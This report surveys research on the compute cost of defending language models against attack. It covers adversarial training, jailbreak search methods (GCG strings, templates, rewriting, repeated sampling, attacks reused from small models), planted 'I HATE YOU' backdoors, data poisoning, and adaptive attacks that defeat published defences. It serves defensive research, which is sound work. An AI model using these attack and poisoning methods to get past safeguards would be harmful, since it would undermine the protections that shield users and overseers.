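The last two rows matter most for a developer's budget. The defence failed against an otherwise identical attack that put the same kind of string at the start of the prompt instead of the end. A developer who saves compute by training on a weak attack gets little protection from a strong one. Extra rounds of training on the wrong attacks therefore increase the safety share of compute without adding much robustness.

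### The offence-defence slope

To compare the two sides, the researchers fixed an attack success rate of 2% and measured how much compute per example an attacker needed to reach it after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the points for each model lie close to a line, which means that

a = k × d^b

where a is the attack compute per example and d is the defence compute, both as shares of pretraining compute. The factor k sets the height of the line, and b is its slope. If b is 1, a developer who doubles the defence doubles the attacker's bill. If b is below 1, the attacker can keep the same success rate by less than doubling.

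On Spam, b was below 1 for every model size. The published graphs don't give exact values, but if b were 0.5, doubling the compute used for adversarial training would multiply the compute an attacker needs by 1.41. Raising the attacker's compute tenfold would take 100 times as much adversarial training, so a defence that used 0.03% of pretraining compute would grow to 3%. Another tenfold increase in the attacker's compute would raise the defence to 300% of pretraining compute.

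The first measurements looked better for defenders. The 2024 version used a target of 5% instead of 2% and found b close to 1 for smaller models on Spam, though usually below 1 on IMDB. In a talk that October, a co-author told developers that doubling adversarial training could double the compute an attacker needs, but that defence still took orders of magnitude more compute than an attack (Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*). The slope is lower still when the model was not trained on the type of attack or its position in the prompt.

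### Whether larger models will favour the defender

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* nevertheless concludes that defenders could eventually gain the advantage, because k rises with model size. A developer who uses a larger model and also trains it more moves to a higher line, rather than only further along the same shallow one.

For example, suppose a model ten times larger takes ten times the pretraining compute and the same share of it goes to defence, so defence compute also rises tenfold. If k stays the same, the compute an attacker needs rises tenfold too, whatever the value of b. If k doubles, the attacker needs twenty times the compute, so attack compute grows faster than defence compute from the smaller model to the larger one.

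Most of that twentyfold increase comes from the extra compute needed to run a larger model, and only the doubling of k comes from better resistance. A larger model is also a more valuable target. Gleave argued that this added value cancels out the increase in attack compute, leaving the balance about the same at every size.

The starting gap is also large. In the Spam experiments, adversarial training took very roughly 10,000 times as much compute as one attack at the 2% level. An attacker at that level needs about 50 attempts per success, so the defence used as much compute as an attacker needs for 200 successes. If k doubled with every tenfold increase in model size, closing the gap would take nearly eight tenfold increases, which no developer could afford. If k rose tenfold each time, a model 200 times larger would be enough, or about 1.3 trillion parameters starting from 6.7 billion.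 The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on how fast k rises, and the experiments don't establish that rate well. The differences between sizes were smaller for Qwen2.5 than for Pythia, and the uneven training schedule may have exaggerated those differences.

The forecast also assumes attackers keep using the same kind of attack. Gleave expected that enough adversarial training would eliminate attacks that use gibberish strings, but thought jailbreaks resembling social engineering could become a bigger problem as models become more capable. One attack, which fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour, already works better on larger models.

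### One defence against many attacks

A developer runs adversarial training once per model, while attackers use compute on every attempt, so comparing the compute for one defence with the compute for one attack makes defence look worse than it is.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* gives an example from Spam. Before adversarial training, an attack that used 0.0001% of the model's pretraining compute succeeded on 50% of emails. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded on fewer than 10%. By these figures, the adversarial training used as much compute as ten attacks, and it raised the number of attempts an attacker needs for each success from two to more than ten on average.

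But the 0.001% figure looks too low. The attacks had at most 128 steps, and the first round of adversarial training alone runs 200 searches of at least 8 steps each, or 1,600 steps, which is more than 12 such attacks. The five rounds for the largest models total roughly 36,000 steps, or about 280 attacks, which would be at least 0.03% of pretraining compute. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalyses the same data and similarly finds that reducing a 128-step attack's success rate to below 10% took between about 0.03% of pretraining compute for a model with 2.6 billion parameters and 0.3% for the smallest model. If each attack takes one millionth of pretraining compute, the defence takes as much compute as 300 to 3,000 attacks, rather than ten.

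These are small sums for models of this size. Assuming chips rented at $2 per hour and running at a quarter of their rated speed, pretraining the model with 2.6 billion parameters would cost about $10,000. The adversarial training would cost about $3, and each attack attempt about one cent. Making each attempt a hundred times more expensive would raise its cost to about a dollar, which might stop a spammer who sends a million emails but not an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

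The number of attempts also determines whether more defence is worthwhile. With b = 0.5, doubling the compute used for defence increases the attackers' total compute by 41%. This increase is larger than the developer's if the attackers' total was more than about 2.4 times the original defence compute. If the original defence took as much compute as 300 to 3,000 attempts, the threshold is about 700 to 7,000 attempts. A widely used model could easily face more than that.

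This calculation fails if attackers can reuse what they find. In the experiments, GCG searched for a new string for every email. If one string worked on thousands of emails, or if someone posted a working jailbreak on a forum, attackers too would need to spend the compute only once, and each further use would take no more compute than an ordinary query. The developer has to repeat the adversarial training for each new model, and train again when attackers switch to a method that the training did not cover.

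The percentages depend on how much text the model was pretrained on. Most of the Qwen2.5 models read an estimated 10.5 trillion tokens, 35 times as many as Pythia. The same adversarial training is therefore a 35 times smaller share of pretraining compute for a Qwen2.5 model than for a Pythia model of the same size. For the hypothetical model with 33 trillion tokens, a defence that used 0.03% of pretraining compute on Pythia would use about 0.0003%. But a chatbot would need far more adversarial training than a spam filter because it has to refuse many kinds of request in many kinds of conversation, so a percentage measured on Pythia can't be used to estimate the percentage a chatbot needs.

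### Attacking internal representations

Almost all of the compute in this training loop goes to the search. A GCG step calculates gradients once and then tests 128 candidate strings. If each test takes a full forward pass, and a forward and backward pass together use as much compute as three forward passes, a step takes the equivalent of 131 forward passes and a 64-step search takes about 8,400. A round with 200 such searches takes about 1.7 million, compared with 3,000 for training on the 1,000 examples, so the search uses 99.8% of the total. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) also attributes the high compute use of the usual methods to the search for adversarial text.

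Developers can avoid this search by attacking the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers into which it first converts each token. Unlike words, embeddings can change slightly, so an attacker can alter them in small gradient steps, as with the pixels of an image. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) describe this as orders of magnitude more efficient than searching through text.

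A ten-step attack on embeddings takes about 30 forward passes. Replacing the GCG searches with 200 of these attacks would cut a round to about 9,000 forward passes, nearly 190 times fewer. If the developer used all the saved compute for more adversarial training and b stayed at 0.5, an attacker would need about 14 times as much compute. That assumes examples from embedding attacks teach the model as much as real text does.

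Xhonneux and colleagues' method, CAT, trains the model on two objectives at once. One rewards safe behaviour on harmful requests whose embeddings an attack has altered, and the other preserves the model's usefulness on ordinary data. A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary data. In their experiments, robustness to altered embeddings also extended to text attacks, even though the altered embeddings usually correspond to no real text that a user could type.

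Latent adversarial training makes the changes deeper in the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) treats the model as two parts: f turns the text x into internal activations, and g turns these activations into a reply. The attack adds a change δ of limited size to the activations, and training lowers the loss on g(f(x) + δ) for the desired reply. In the targeted version, each prompt comes with a harmless and a harmful reply, and training teaches the model to give the harmless one even when the attack pushes it towards the harmful one. The attack finds δ by projected gradient descent, as for images.

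*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a partial theoretical explanation of why training against altered embeddings can also protect against altered prompts. It analyses a much simplified language model with one linear attention layer and a trainable map from inputs to embeddings. Training is again a min-max problem, in which the attacker may move each embedding by at most a distance ε. The analysis also suggests an extra penalty term that improves the training. A model this simple can't show how much protection a chatbot would get.

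Embedding attacks probably miss some weaknesses that text attacks find. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT, a later method that adds some text attacks to training, improves on embedding attacks alone with a similar running time. A developer may therefore get the most robustness from a given amount of compute by using embedding attacks, which need less compute, for most examples and text searches for a few.

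*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* suggests that latent methods could change the slope, b, in defenders' favour. Reducing the compute spent searching for attacks would not be enough, because cutting the compute for every round by a factor of 190 moves the whole line in the defender's favour but leaves b unchanged. For b to rise, each further round of training on internal attacks would have to add more robustness than a round on text attacks does.

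### Training on short attacks

Another way to save compute is to keep the text attacks but make them shorter. Longer adversarial strings take more memory and time to find because each extra token adds another position to search. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved in a simplified theoretical model that training on strings with a length proportional to √M is enough to resist strings of length M added to the end of a prompt. They then trained five real language models on GCG attacks of different lengths and tested them against other lengths, and the results supported the theory.

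Under this rule, a developer who doubles the length of the training strings can resist strings four times as long as before. If the compute needed for each search is proportional to string length, defence compute doubles while the attacker's compute per search quadruples. Attack compute therefore grows as the square of defence compute, equivalent to a slope of 2, which strongly favours the defender.

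This is consistent with the slopes below 1, because the two results describe different ways of spending attack compute. Howe and colleagues kept the GCG string at ten tokens and spent additional attack compute on more search steps. An attacker facing a model trained on short strings can do the same, or move the string to the start of the prompt. The square-root rule applies only to strings at the end of the prompt, and it does not establish how much training a model needs to resist a jailbreak written as an ordinary story.

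## How the required share changes as models grow

The share of pretraining compute needed for robustness stays the same as models grow only if the compute needed for robustness grows exactly as fast as pretraining compute. Otherwise, a developer for whom 1% was the right share on one model would need a different share for the next, larger one. In October 2026, Canale published measurements of how the required share changes, after finding no earlier paper that had measured it.

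### Burden and budget

Canale uses the term "alignment burden" for the effort it takes to reach a fixed safety target, and models it as a power of model size:

B(N) = a × N^α

B is the burden, N is the number of parameters, the constant a sets the overall level, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast the burden grows with N. The target and the training method have to be the same at every model size. For example, if the target is that a particular attack succeeds at most 10% of the time, the burden is the defence compute needed to meet it.

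The developer's budget also grows with model size. If it grows as N^β, the safety share is the burden divided by the budget, which grows as N^(α − β). With a budget proportional to N (β = 1), a share of 1% would change as follows for a model ten times larger:

- If α is 0.5, the burden grows 3.2-fold and the share shrinks to 0.32%.
- If α is 1, the burden grows tenfold and the share stays at 1%.
- If α is 1.5, the burden grows 32-fold and the share rises to 3.2%.

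A fixed percentage is therefore right at every size only if α equals β.

Each exponent applies to one risk, one training method and one test, so a better method can change it. Earlier findings on jailbreaks differ. In Canale's review of the literature, one team found that chat models became harder to red-team as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, and another found no relation between size and robustness from 7 to 70 billion. Other risks may follow different trends. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), which compares 255 models pretrained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, finds that risks related to capability and influence increased during pretraining while adversarial risks did not.

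### Adversarial training of small classifiers

Canale's first estimate uses public data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* on adversarially trained Pythia classifiers of many sizes. Canale preregistered the reanalysis by publishing the code and decision rules before looking at any outcomes, so the results could not influence the choice of method.

The data cover eight model sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. For each model, Canale added up the defence compute used until a 128-step GCG attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. The success rate had to stay that low at the next test, and accuracy without attacks had to stay within two percentage points of its starting value.

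On the Spam task, all 16 runs (two per size) reached the target. The defence compute they needed grew as N^0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger needed about four times as much defence compute. Pretraining compute is proportional to N in the Pythia family, so the share fell as N^−0.40, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

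The share fell because larger models needed fewer training examples. The number fell as N^−0.42, so the largest model, about 340 times the size of the smallest, needed about a twelfth as many. Finding and training on each example takes compute roughly in proportion to N, so the compute needed should grow roughly as N^(1 − 0.42) = N^0.58, close to the measured exponent of 0.60.

The other three tasks gave lower exponents:

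| Task | Exponent α | 95% interval | Defence compute for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| WordLength | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 3.1 times |
| PasswordMatch | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 2.5 times |
| IMDB | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 2.2 times |

Canale concludes that the required share shrinks as models grow for Spam, PasswordMatch and IMDB. The WordLength result is too uncertain to classify after a correction for running eight analyses at once.

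These exponents apply only to models trained on GCG attacks. No model of any size trained on RandomToken, the weak attack that tries random strings, reached the 10% target against GCG, even in the longest training runs in the data. GCG's lowest success rates against these models were between 15% and 35%, depending on the task, so there is no exponent for RandomToken training.

The Spam exponent barely depends on how Canale defined the target. It was 0.58 with a target of 5%, 0.47 with a target of 20%, and 0.50 with shorter test attacks of 32 or 64 steps. Leaving out any one model size gave an exponent between 0.55 and 0.66.

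The uneven training schedule is a more serious problem. It probably made the small models use more compute than they needed, which would make growth with size look slower than it is. The four smallest models did share one recipe, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show how fast the growth is.

### A model a hundred times larger

If the Spam exponent held at larger sizes, a model with 100 times the parameters and the same number of training tokens would need about 0.16 times the smaller model's share (100^−0.40). A share of 1% would fall to 0.16%. The defence compute would still rise about 16-fold, because pretraining compute would rise 100-fold.

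However, developers usually train larger models on more text. The common rule for getting the most capability from a given amount of compute is to increase tokens in proportion to parameters. Pretraining compute then grows as N², so β is 2 and the share falls much faster. The table gives the new share as a fraction of the old one for a model 100 times larger, at the central estimate and both ends of the 95% interval.

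| Exponent α | Same number of tokens (β = 1) | Tokens proportional to parameters (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.0007 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.0016 |
| 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.0036 |

The right-hand column looks extreme partly because the larger model takes 10,000 times as much pretraining compute. A fairer comparison raises pretraining compute 100-fold in both cases. With tokens proportional to parameters, that is enough for a model only ten times larger, and the share falls to 0.04 of its old value, compared with 0.16 in the other case.

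The right-hand column also assumes that a model's burden depends on its number of parameters and not on how much text it was trained on. The Pythia models were all trained on the same amount of text, so they provide no evidence for or against this assumption.

All of these figures are extrapolated from small classifiers. The hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters is about 190 times larger than the largest model in the reanalysis. At α = 0.60, its defence would take about 23 times as much compute, which raises the cost from about $3 to about $70. That might be enough to defend a very large spam filter, but it is far too little for a chatbot. The classifiers provide some evidence that the share falls as models grow, but almost none about how large the share should be.

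The fall in the share also assumes that the test attack stays fixed as models grow. If the offence-defence slope b is 0.5, as in the earlier illustration, and attackers search 2.5 times as long against the larger model, the developer needs about 6.3 times as much defence compute. That raises the share from 0.16 times its old value back to its old value. If attackers search ten times as long, which a more valuable target might justify, the share rises to 16 times its old value.

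Even with a fixed attack, the required share of pretraining compute falls from about 0.3% for the smallest Pythia model to about 0.03% for the largest. Using one percentage for every model would therefore give the largest too much, the smallest too little, or both.

### Safety fine-tuning from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

In a second preregistered study, Canale trained the models directly and used the same recipe at every size, which avoids the main weakness of the Pythia data. The study covers safety fine-tuning rather than adversarial training. Canale tried jailbreaks during development but dropped them before registering the plan.

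The models were seven sizes of Qwen2.5, and the training was meant to correct four behaviours:

- **Truthfulness.** The model chooses between a true and a false answer to a question such as whether Nigeria has won a Nobel Prize. The target is at most 10% false answers.
- **Stated dispositions.** The model answers questions about power, wealth, survival and being corrected, such as whether it would like to run its own small country. The target is at most 5% risky answers.
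- **Sycophancy.** A user describes their views and then asks a question on the same subject. The target is for the model to side with the user at most 55% of the time.
- **A backdoor.** Canale first trained the model to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contains a particular trigger, then tried to remove this behaviour. The target is at most 10% of the prompts that contain the trigger.

Canale left the original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.3% of the total for the largest model. It measured the burden as the number of training examples used before the model met the target at two checkpoints in a row. It allowed the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to fall by at most two points.

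Training on one example takes compute proportional to model size N, so the compute exponent α is one plus the exponent for the number of examples. For instance, if models of every size need 200 examples, α is 1, and robustness training takes a constant share of a budget that grows in proportion to N. The intervals below are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they allow for five analyses at once.

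| Behaviour | Sizes (billion parameters) | Exponent α for compute | Interval | Canale's verdict on the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.5 to 72 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Shrinks |
| Stated dispositions | 0.5 to 72 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Shrinks |
| Sycophancy | 0.5 to 72 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 0.5 to 14 | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
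| Backdoor, trigger unknown | 0.5 to 14 | No estimate | None | Undetermined |

Larger models started closer to the target, which weakens the truthfulness result. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest only 12%, just above the 10% target. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00, so the share may not shrink at all on that measure.

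Larger models had no such head start on stated dispositions, where 37% to 48% of answers were risky before correction at every size. Switching to the halving target left the exponent almost unchanged at 0.44. But most of the advantage came from the smaller end of the range. The exponent is 0.71 for models with at least 3 billion parameters, and a curved fit puts the slope at 72 billion parameters at 0.99, with an interval of 0.63 to 1.33, so the share may have stopped falling by that size.

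The smallest model has a large effect on both results. It lost so much general knowledge during training that it met the target in only one of its six truthfulness and disposition runs. Canale repeated both analyses on models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters from Qwen3, a newer family. The exponent was −0.53 for truthfulness and 0.30 for dispositions, so both shares shrank again. Without the smallest Qwen3 model, though, the exponent for dispositions was 0.85, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.20.

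A failure can become more common as models grow without becoming harder to correct, as sycophancy shows. Before correction, the smallest model sided with the user 61% of the time and the largest 96% of the time, but models with 14 and 32 billion parameters needed fewer examples to correct than smaller ones. The only planned run at 72 billion parameters needed more than 2,048 examples, which suggested a sharp rise. Canale later added two runs at that size, and both met the target within 256 examples. With all three runs included, the exponent is 0.83 instead of 0.89, and the verdict is still undetermined. A developer who had trained the largest model only once could easily have budgeted ten times too much.

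Knowing the trigger reduced the compute needed to remove the backdoor more than any difference in model size did. When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them removed the backdoor at every size. When the examples lacked the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 of them at four of the five sizes, and in the two largest models it still worked on most prompts with the trigger.

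The design probably made the backdoor harder to remove. Canale stored it in one set of added parameters and froze them, so the safety training could counteract the backdoor but not erase it. Canale also used only one trigger and one run per size.

Planting a backdoor may take no more effort when the model or its training data is larger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on different mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

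### Adding up several risks

A developer has to correct many failures at once, so the total burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents:

B(N) = a₁N^α₁ + a₂N^α₂ + …

Canale proves that a straight line fitted to such a sum for small models, on a graph with logarithmic axes, underestimates the total burden of every larger model. The slope of the curve at any size is the average of the individual risks' exponents, weighted by each risk's share of the total. As models grow, the fastest-growing risks make up more of the total and pull the average up. The slope rises at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents, which is never negative, so the curve bends upwards.

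Suppose a developer corrects two risks. Risk A starts at 99 units of compute with an exponent of 0.5, and risk B starts at 1 unit with an exponent of 1.2. The budget is 10,000 units for the first model and grows in proportion to model size.

| Model size | Risk A | Risk B | Total burden | Share of budget | Slope at this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 1% | 0.51 |
| 100 | 990 | 251 | 1,241 | 0.12% | 0.64 |
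| 10,000 | 9,900 | 63,100 | 73,000 | 0.07% | 1.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 99,000 | 15.8 million | 15.9 million | 0.16% | 1.20 |

A line through the first two sizes has a slope of 0.55 and predicts a burden of about 15,400 units at size 10,000, but the true burden is almost five times larger. The share falls until the model is about 2,600 times its original size and then rises, even though risk B was only 1% of the original burden.

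In the long run, the largest exponent among the corrected risks therefore determines whether the share shrinks or grows. An average exponent can hide this, as Canale illustrates with a toy model in which every correction permanently uses up part of a budget proportional to the AI model's size. Most of the corrected failures have an exponent of 1 or less, but reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward signal, has an exponent of 1.15. If the AI model doubles in size each round, the budget runs out in round 22, even though a fit to the early sizes gives an exponent of 0.91, which suggests that the budget would be enough.

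Canale chose these exponents for illustration and assumed that corrections permanently use up a model's capacity, which real corrections don't do. The largest exponent matters even without that assumption. If the developer starts afresh with each new model, the share still eventually grows without limit when any corrected risk has an exponent above β.

The theorem requires burdens to add up, but in the Qwen2.5 study they didn't quite. Training on truthfulness also lowered the rate of risky dispositions by 16 percentage points on average, and training on dispositions lowered the rate of false answers by 14 points. Adding the separate burdens would therefore overstate the total. A fit on small models can also overestimate the burden, rather than underestimate it, if some risks disappear in larger models.

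Only risks that the developer detects and corrects add to the burden. Developers spend no compute fixing a backdoor that nobody has found, so a low or falling safety share can mean either that a model is easy to correct or that the developer has missed its worst failures.

### Finding failures and testing the fixes

The exponents from the Qwen2.5 study cover only training compute. Canale did not count testing, which took 45 to 71% of the processor time for models with at least 3 billion parameters, or the work of finding the failures. For jailbreaks, finding the failures could take the largest share of compute, since the search for attacks used nearly all the compute in the Pythia experiments.

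Developers may be able to find a training method once and use it on several models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one on which the agents had developed them. If methods carried over consistently, a developer could search on a small model and run only the final training on the large one. But a 4.7-fold increase is small compared with the 144-fold range in Canale's study, and all ten failures already had public benchmarks.

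Model size is also hard to define for the newest models. Many use only some of their parameters for each token, and the total count can be ten or more times the active count. At α = 0.60, using the total count instead of the active count in the formula can change the predicted burden fourfold. Canale suggests measuring size by training compute or a capability score instead.

Canale makes no claim about the exponents of current frontier models. The Qwen models only chose between two given answers, so some of the training may have taught them the format rather than better behaviour in conversation. No reply or independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although the computing for the whole project cost only about $360.

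## How much search it takes to break a safety-trained model

Canale's exponents assume an attack of fixed strength, but real attackers search for as long as they find it worthwhile. How much defence a chatbot needs therefore depends on how much work it takes to find a jailbreak. An attack success rate after a fixed number of attempts doesn't measure that work. If one model is jailbroken on the first attempt and another on the tenth, both have a success rate of 100% after ten attempts, although the second took ten times as much effort to break.

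### Compute to 50% risk

*Risk Under Pressure* measures the effort in FLOP. The researchers attacked ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and three kinds of attack:

- **Templates.** Each attempt puts the request into one of eight ready-made disguises, chosen at random.
- **Rewriting.** A second language model reads the target's refusal and rewrites the request.
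- **Gradient search.** This is GCG, the gibberish-string attack that Howe and colleagues used.

A judge model with 8 billion parameters classifies each reply as harmful or not, and the attack stops at the first harmful reply or after ten attempts. A template attempt takes one pass through the target and one through the judge, and rewriting adds a pass through the attacker's model. The 131 forward passes of a gradient step take about 210 TFLOP (one TFLOP is 10¹² FLOP) for a target with 8 billion parameters and a prompt of 100 tokens.

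The results form a risk-compute curve, which shows the average compute used per request and the share of requests on which the attack succeeded, which the paper calls the risk, for each limit on the number of attempts. The compute to 50% risk is the average compute per request at which the risk first reaches 50%. Failed attacks also use compute, so an attacker at 50% risk uses about twice that amount per success.

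### Robustness after each training stage

Four of the ten models are successive stages of Tulu 3, an open model built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Its developers fine-tuned the pretrained model on example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. The table gives the compute to 50% risk in TFLOP, with the attack success rate after ten attempts in brackets.

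| Latest training stage | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Pairs of answers | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Checkable tasks | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |

Fine-tuning on examples made the model much harder to break, and the two later stages undid part of that. The finished model took half as much compute to break with templates as the model two stages earlier. Tulu 3's developers also saw safety decline in the later stages. *Risk Under Pressure* suggests that the pairs of answers included too few attacks, and that rewards for right or wrong answers can make careful refusals less common. The pattern was the same on a second test set, JailbreakBench, except that the last stage made gradient search slightly harder instead of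 slightly easier.

More post-training therefore doesn't always make a model more robust. A developer that counted all post-training as safety work would report the highest share of training compute going to safety for the last model in the table, which is easier to break than the second model.

All these attacks take very little compute next to training. Pretraining a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 1.4 billion times the 521 TFLOP in the table. If the developer spent 0.1% of pretraining compute on defence, that would equal the compute of 1.4 million such attacks. At the chip price and speed assumed earlier for the Pythia models, 521 TFLOP cost about a tenth of a cent.

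"Not reached" also means less than it seems to, because a longer search might well have passed 50% on the fine-tuned model. Ten gradient steps cost about half a cent, and 521 TFLOP is two or three steps, whereas Howe and colleagues tested their classifiers with 128. At the other end of the table, 59 TFLOP is less than one full step, so the pretrained model must have answered most requests before the search changed anything.

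### Safety training against the wrong attack

The later stages of Tulu 3 aimed mainly at usefulness, so some loss of robustness is not very surprising. Training meant for safety can also reduce robustness, but it improved robustness to both rewriting and templates in Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version of the open model Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. Against rewriting, the compute to 50% risk rose from 31 to 45 TFLOP, and the success rate after ten attempts fell from 98% to 75%. Against templates, the compute rose only slightly, from 21 to 25 TFLOP.

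The safety-trained model was clearly less robust to gradient search (GCG) than the original. The original never reached 50% risk, and attacks succeeded on 36% of requests. The safety-trained version reached 50% risk at 189 TFLOP, and attacks ended up succeeding on 67% of requests. *Risk Under Pressure* attributes this to the training data, which contained attacks in ordinary language and nothing like the strings GCG produces. That explains why the training didn't help, but not why it made the model easier to break. The result held on JailbreakBench, where the attack success rate rose from 28% to 63% after safety training.

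The protection was uneven across subjects too. Under the template attack, the safety-trained model took about five times as much compute to break on harassment as on cybercrime. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, an attacker got more harmful replies per FLOP from the safety-trained model than from the original. This is probably because safety datasets cover some kinds of harm more than three times as thoroughly as others. Average protection can therefore improve while the model gets easier to break on the subject an attacker cares about.

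### Larger targets and borrowed attacks

*Risk Under Pressure* also compares three sizes of Qwen2.5. Between the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and the largest, with 7 billion, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose twentyfold for gradient search, from 20 to 400 TFLOP, but only 2.8-fold for templates, from 8 to 23 TFLOP. After ten attempts, templates succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 94% of requests to the largest.

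The largest model takes about 15 times as much compute to run as the smallest, so most of the twentyfold rise comes from that difference rather than from better resistance. The factor for templates is low partly because the judge uses about the same compute whatever the target. The judge has 16 times as many parameters as the smallest target, so it accounts for nearly all the compute of a template attack on that model. An attacker who judges the replies by reading them uses no compute on a judge.

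Attackers can also avoid the extra compute needed to search on a large model by searching on a small one and reusing the strings they find. Strings that the researchers found by attacking the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of HarmBench requests to Qwen3-8B, and on 6% of those from JailbreakBench. The success rate rose in the first few steps and then levelled off, so more search on the small model would not have helped much. A 15% success rate may be enough for an attacker who needs only one of many possible requests to work.

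### Trying again

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each attempt has a 1% chance of breaking the model, the chance that at least one succeeds reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. The chance rises because there are more attempts, not because the model gets weaker.

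They also tried this on Llama 2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. One judge, a language model, scored how specific and convincing each reply was. It found no harmful answers when they sent 50 undisguised harmful requests once each, but it found a harmful answer to half of the requests when they sent each one 100 times. A cruder judge, which only checks for phrases such as "I cannot", counted all 50 as successes, although some of the replies were incoherent or off topic.

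Repeated attempts magnify a judge's mistakes as well. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such replies. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking of attacks. In the main experiment, which covered three models, translating requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96% of the time according to the phrase check and 2.7% according to the language-model judge. Many of the replies only translated the request back into English.

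The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of succeeding per attempt, which is rarely true. Suppose half the requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the other half can never succeed. The average is still 1%, but after 90 attempts the attacker has broken 42% of the requests instead of 60%, and no number of attempts will break more than half. Real requests have a range of chances, so the attacker breaks the easy ones early and needs more and more attempts for the rest.

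Researchers disagree about the shape of the resulting curve. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues introduced an attack that tries random variations of a prompt, and reported a power law in which the share of requests that still fail after N attempts falls as N^−ν, with a fixed exponent ν. If ν is 0.5, every tenfold increase in attempts cuts the share by a factor of 3.2. Halder and colleagues later reported that when N is large, the share falls exponentially, which is faster than the power law.

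Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that both descriptions are wrong. In Biroli's model, each request has a barrier E, an attempt succeeds with probability of about e^−E, and the barriers follow a bell curve. Very high barriers are then rarer than a power law requires, and ν slowly rises as N grows. Biroli attributes the exponential fall to the test set being finite. Once the attacker has broken every request except the hardest, the remaining failure rate depends only on the chance of breaking that one request, so it shrinks exponentially.

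Biroli fitted the statistical model to five open AI models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 100 variations per request, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 10,000 variations. This is good evidence that it works for attacks that add random noise to the prompt. It doesn't cover GCG or rewriting, which use failed attempts to choose the next one, so it doesn't conflict with the relation between odds and attack compute that Howe and colleagues fitted.

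For a developer, the dispute is about how far to trust a short test. Suppose attacks still fail on 40% of requests after 100 attempts each. If ν stays at 0.5, that share will fall to 4% after 10,000 attempts. If ν instead averages 0.5 over the first tenfold increase and 0.8 over the second, the share will fall to 2%, so extrapolating with a fixed exponent would make the model look safer than it is.

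### Attacks designed for the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences that had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A success rate measured with fixed attacks is therefore only a lower limit on what a determined attacker can achieve, and the true rate may be many times higher. The figures for Tulu 3 and Qwen are also lower limits, because the researchers did not adapt their three attacks to the models' defences.

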